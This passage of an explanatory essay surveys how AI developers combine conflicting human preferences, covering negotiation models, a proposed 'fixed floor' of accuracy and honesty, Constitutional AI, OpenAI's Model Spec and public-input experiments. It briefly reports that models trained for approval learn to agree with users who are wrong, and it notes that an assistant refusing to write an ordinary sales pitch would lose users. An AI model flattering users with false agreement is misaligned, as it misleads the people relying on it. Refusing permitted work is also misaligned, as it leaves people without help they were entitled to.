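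This affects how developers should combine the judgments. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Counting everyone equally makes sense for estimating users' immediate enjoyment, but developers might give copyright holders a veto when deciding what the model ought to do. For judgments of harm, the researchers suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the effects. They therefore still aggregate judgments, but as a way to gather information.

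"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that the people affected by an AI system negotiate the standards for its role. Standards would differ between systems. For example, an assistant would promote its user's interests without harming others, while a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. The paper calls this approach contractualist, after theories that base moral rules on agreement. It argues that the approach is more realistic than building one system to maximise everyone's preferences, because no developer would have an incentive to build such a system. It also suggests that people would agree more easily on a few norms than on a scale for comparing every outcome.

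But negotiation is another way of settling disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that a model's constitution combines people's preferences about principles instead of responses, and that someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose two approaches for when people can't agree. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. In the three-response example, group 1 would then get response A and group 2 would get response B. If people need a shared standard, developers can use the norms that those people would hypothetically agree on.

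The second reply brings back the original problem, because the result depends on how developers model the negotiation. A standard model by the mathematician John Nash selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed. The two groups in the example count as equal parties here. If failure leaves them with the starting policy, which gives each response a third of the time, they agree on a policy that gives A 32% of the time. If failure leaves both with a rating of 0, they agree on a policy that gives A 7% of the time.

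Written norms do have the advantage that people can inspect and challenge them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of language-technology research, found that studies often do not specify what they align a model with or whose values they use. It warns that leaving these assumptions unstated can make one society's judgments look universal.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that even a fair negotiation can endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. They want developers to set a minimum standard before considering what people prefer. Under their proposal, a model should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. If no helpful response meets these constraints, the model should decline.

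Beyond the minimum requirements, they welcome variation. A model can adapt its language and conventions to the user, and should present the range of reasonable views on trade-offs such as economic growth versus conservation.

Their main evidence against relying on approval is that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. They also cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. The European result is weaker evidence about values because the question was about what works, not what is right. They argue that a model matched to local opinion could help people continue corrupt practices that many of them want to escape.

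Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of the floor comes from a particular cultural tradition, but reply that developers can test the floor's parts externally. They say developers can check accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply to everyone. They answer the charge that a floor is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that ordinary preference training represents only the people developers happened to sample with their annotation budget.

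However, the floor doesn't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. One of their leading examples is the physical punishment of children, which parents may lawfully use at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could give advice on it that is accurate, honest and lawful. Evidence that it harms children makes the advice incompetent if the goal is the child's welfare, but Kazeev and Phan don't use the floor to choose between contested goals. Ruling out the advice therefore requires another value, such as children's rights, which people also disagree about.

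Someone also has to decide how strict the floor should be. The paper concedes that users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch, so it settles for a standard of integrity somewhat higher than the surrounding society's.

In the three-response example, suppose A contains a factual error that group 1 likes. The floor removes A, and B wins because everyone prefers it to C. But if all three responses are accurate, honest and lawful, the developer still has to choose between A and B. Many of the contested comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concerned length, format or taste, which such a floor doesn't settle.

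### Written standards in training

Developers already use written standards to produce training labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two responses against a written principle, and its choices replace human judgments of harmlessness in training the reward model. OpenAI uses its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, to guide training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also mentions deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers.

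A judge model that follows a written principle can remove a disagreement before reward training begins. Suppose the judge has both groups' ratings of the three responses. It picks A over B every time if the principle is to choose the response that most people would prefer, and B over A every time if the principle is to avoid responses that many people would rate below 5. Either way, the training data show a unanimous preference instead of a 60–40 split. The principle acts as a voting rule, and changing the training objective later can't recover the missing votes.

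OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It reports that employees can often reach a consensus once they have written down the trade-offs precisely. This resembles the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, except that most of the people affected by the models take no part in it.

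The document contains a small set of rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. The model may adjust its tone and style to the context without being asked, but it should depart from the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if a user or developer explicitly tells it to.

### Contested questions in the October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2026 keeps this distinction. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed style guidance because the best style depends on each user's preferences, language and culture. The model should still approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just to please them.

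Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes an example in which a user who has previously said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits judges' deference to government agencies. The recommended answer describes the ruling and gives the arguments of both supporters and critics. The answer marked as bad criticises the court's conservative majority, though the user didn't ask it to take a side. The rule behind this example addresses the risk that a personalised model will simply agree with its user, but it doesn't cover how many views to include when there are more than two camps.

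The revised document gives users' values more weight in personal decisions. Infobae describes an example in which a model comparing job offers can consider that the user has asked for predictable hours before, as long as it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. The passages Mowshowitz quotes also allow the model to point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

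OpenAI has therefore chosen to have its models adapt to individual users on matters of taste and describe several views on political questions. These rules don't require the model to give each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The rules describe a goal, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges its current models don't fully meet it.

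### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic experiment in letting the public write a model's principles. The researchers chose US adults as the target population, and about 1,000 of them proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and compared a model trained on it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The publicly informed model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. Anthropic later reported adopting one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

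OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, and asked each to review between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and researchers looked for patterns where the two rankings differed. They then proposed changes to the Spec, by hand and with an automated system, and submitted them for internal review.

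Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average gives little information about minorities, since it would also be 80% if three-quarters of participants agreed 90% of the time and the rest agreed only half the time. The result also depends on the model that interprets the document. For example, OpenAI notes that different models could apply an instruction to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" in different ways.

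OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, the exercise led to updated guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the document.

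Participants didn't vote on the rules or see the final proposals, so the researchers couldn't confirm that they had interpreted participants' wishes correctly. The study also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. OpenAI suggests that later work could create several sets of defaults for people with different values.

Language models could make such consultations cheaper by standing in for some of the participants. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested discussions among simulated people, with and without real participants. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their simulated people are unlikely to match any real population. Using simulated people to set policy would raise the same questions about representation as using an unrepresentative panel of raters, and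 nobody could ask the people behind the opinions what they meant.

### What developers disclose about their objectives

Open models provide the clearest information about training objectives. The developers of OLMo 3 report using DPO, and Rufus-Air uses reinforcement learning against a single reward model. Both methods reduce each response to one score. Halpern and colleagues cite several prominent systems whose developers also replaced split votes with majority labels.

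Developers of the leading closed models disclose much less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind confirm that they use human preference data, but the descriptions cited earlier don't explain how they combine conflicting judgments. OpenAI says that the Model Spec isn't a complete account of its training. No major developer appears to have publicly reported training a deployed chatbot with a risk-sensitive, worst-group or game-based objective, or with a calibrated ensemble of reward models, though some may use such methods without disclosing it.

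Some forms of pluralism in deployed products are better documented. OpenAI lets users give custom instructions and has the model draw on memories of earlier conversations. Its rules also allow users to request a particular viewpoint. These features can give different people different answers without a separate reward model for each. The company hasn't said whether it also trains personal reward models.

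Commercial incentives may explain part of the gap between research and use. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that pipelines built for scale, consistency and ease of use favour a single coherent pattern of responses unless an institution commits to preserving several. Testing is also simpler when each prompt has one recommended answer. If a company's test accepts only A, a policy that deliberately gives B 40% of the time will fail 40% of the time.

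The research gives developers limited guidance. Wu and Bodhwani counted 29 papers on pluralism, none of which tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or demographic group. A developer who wanted to offer such coverage would have to collect the evidence first.
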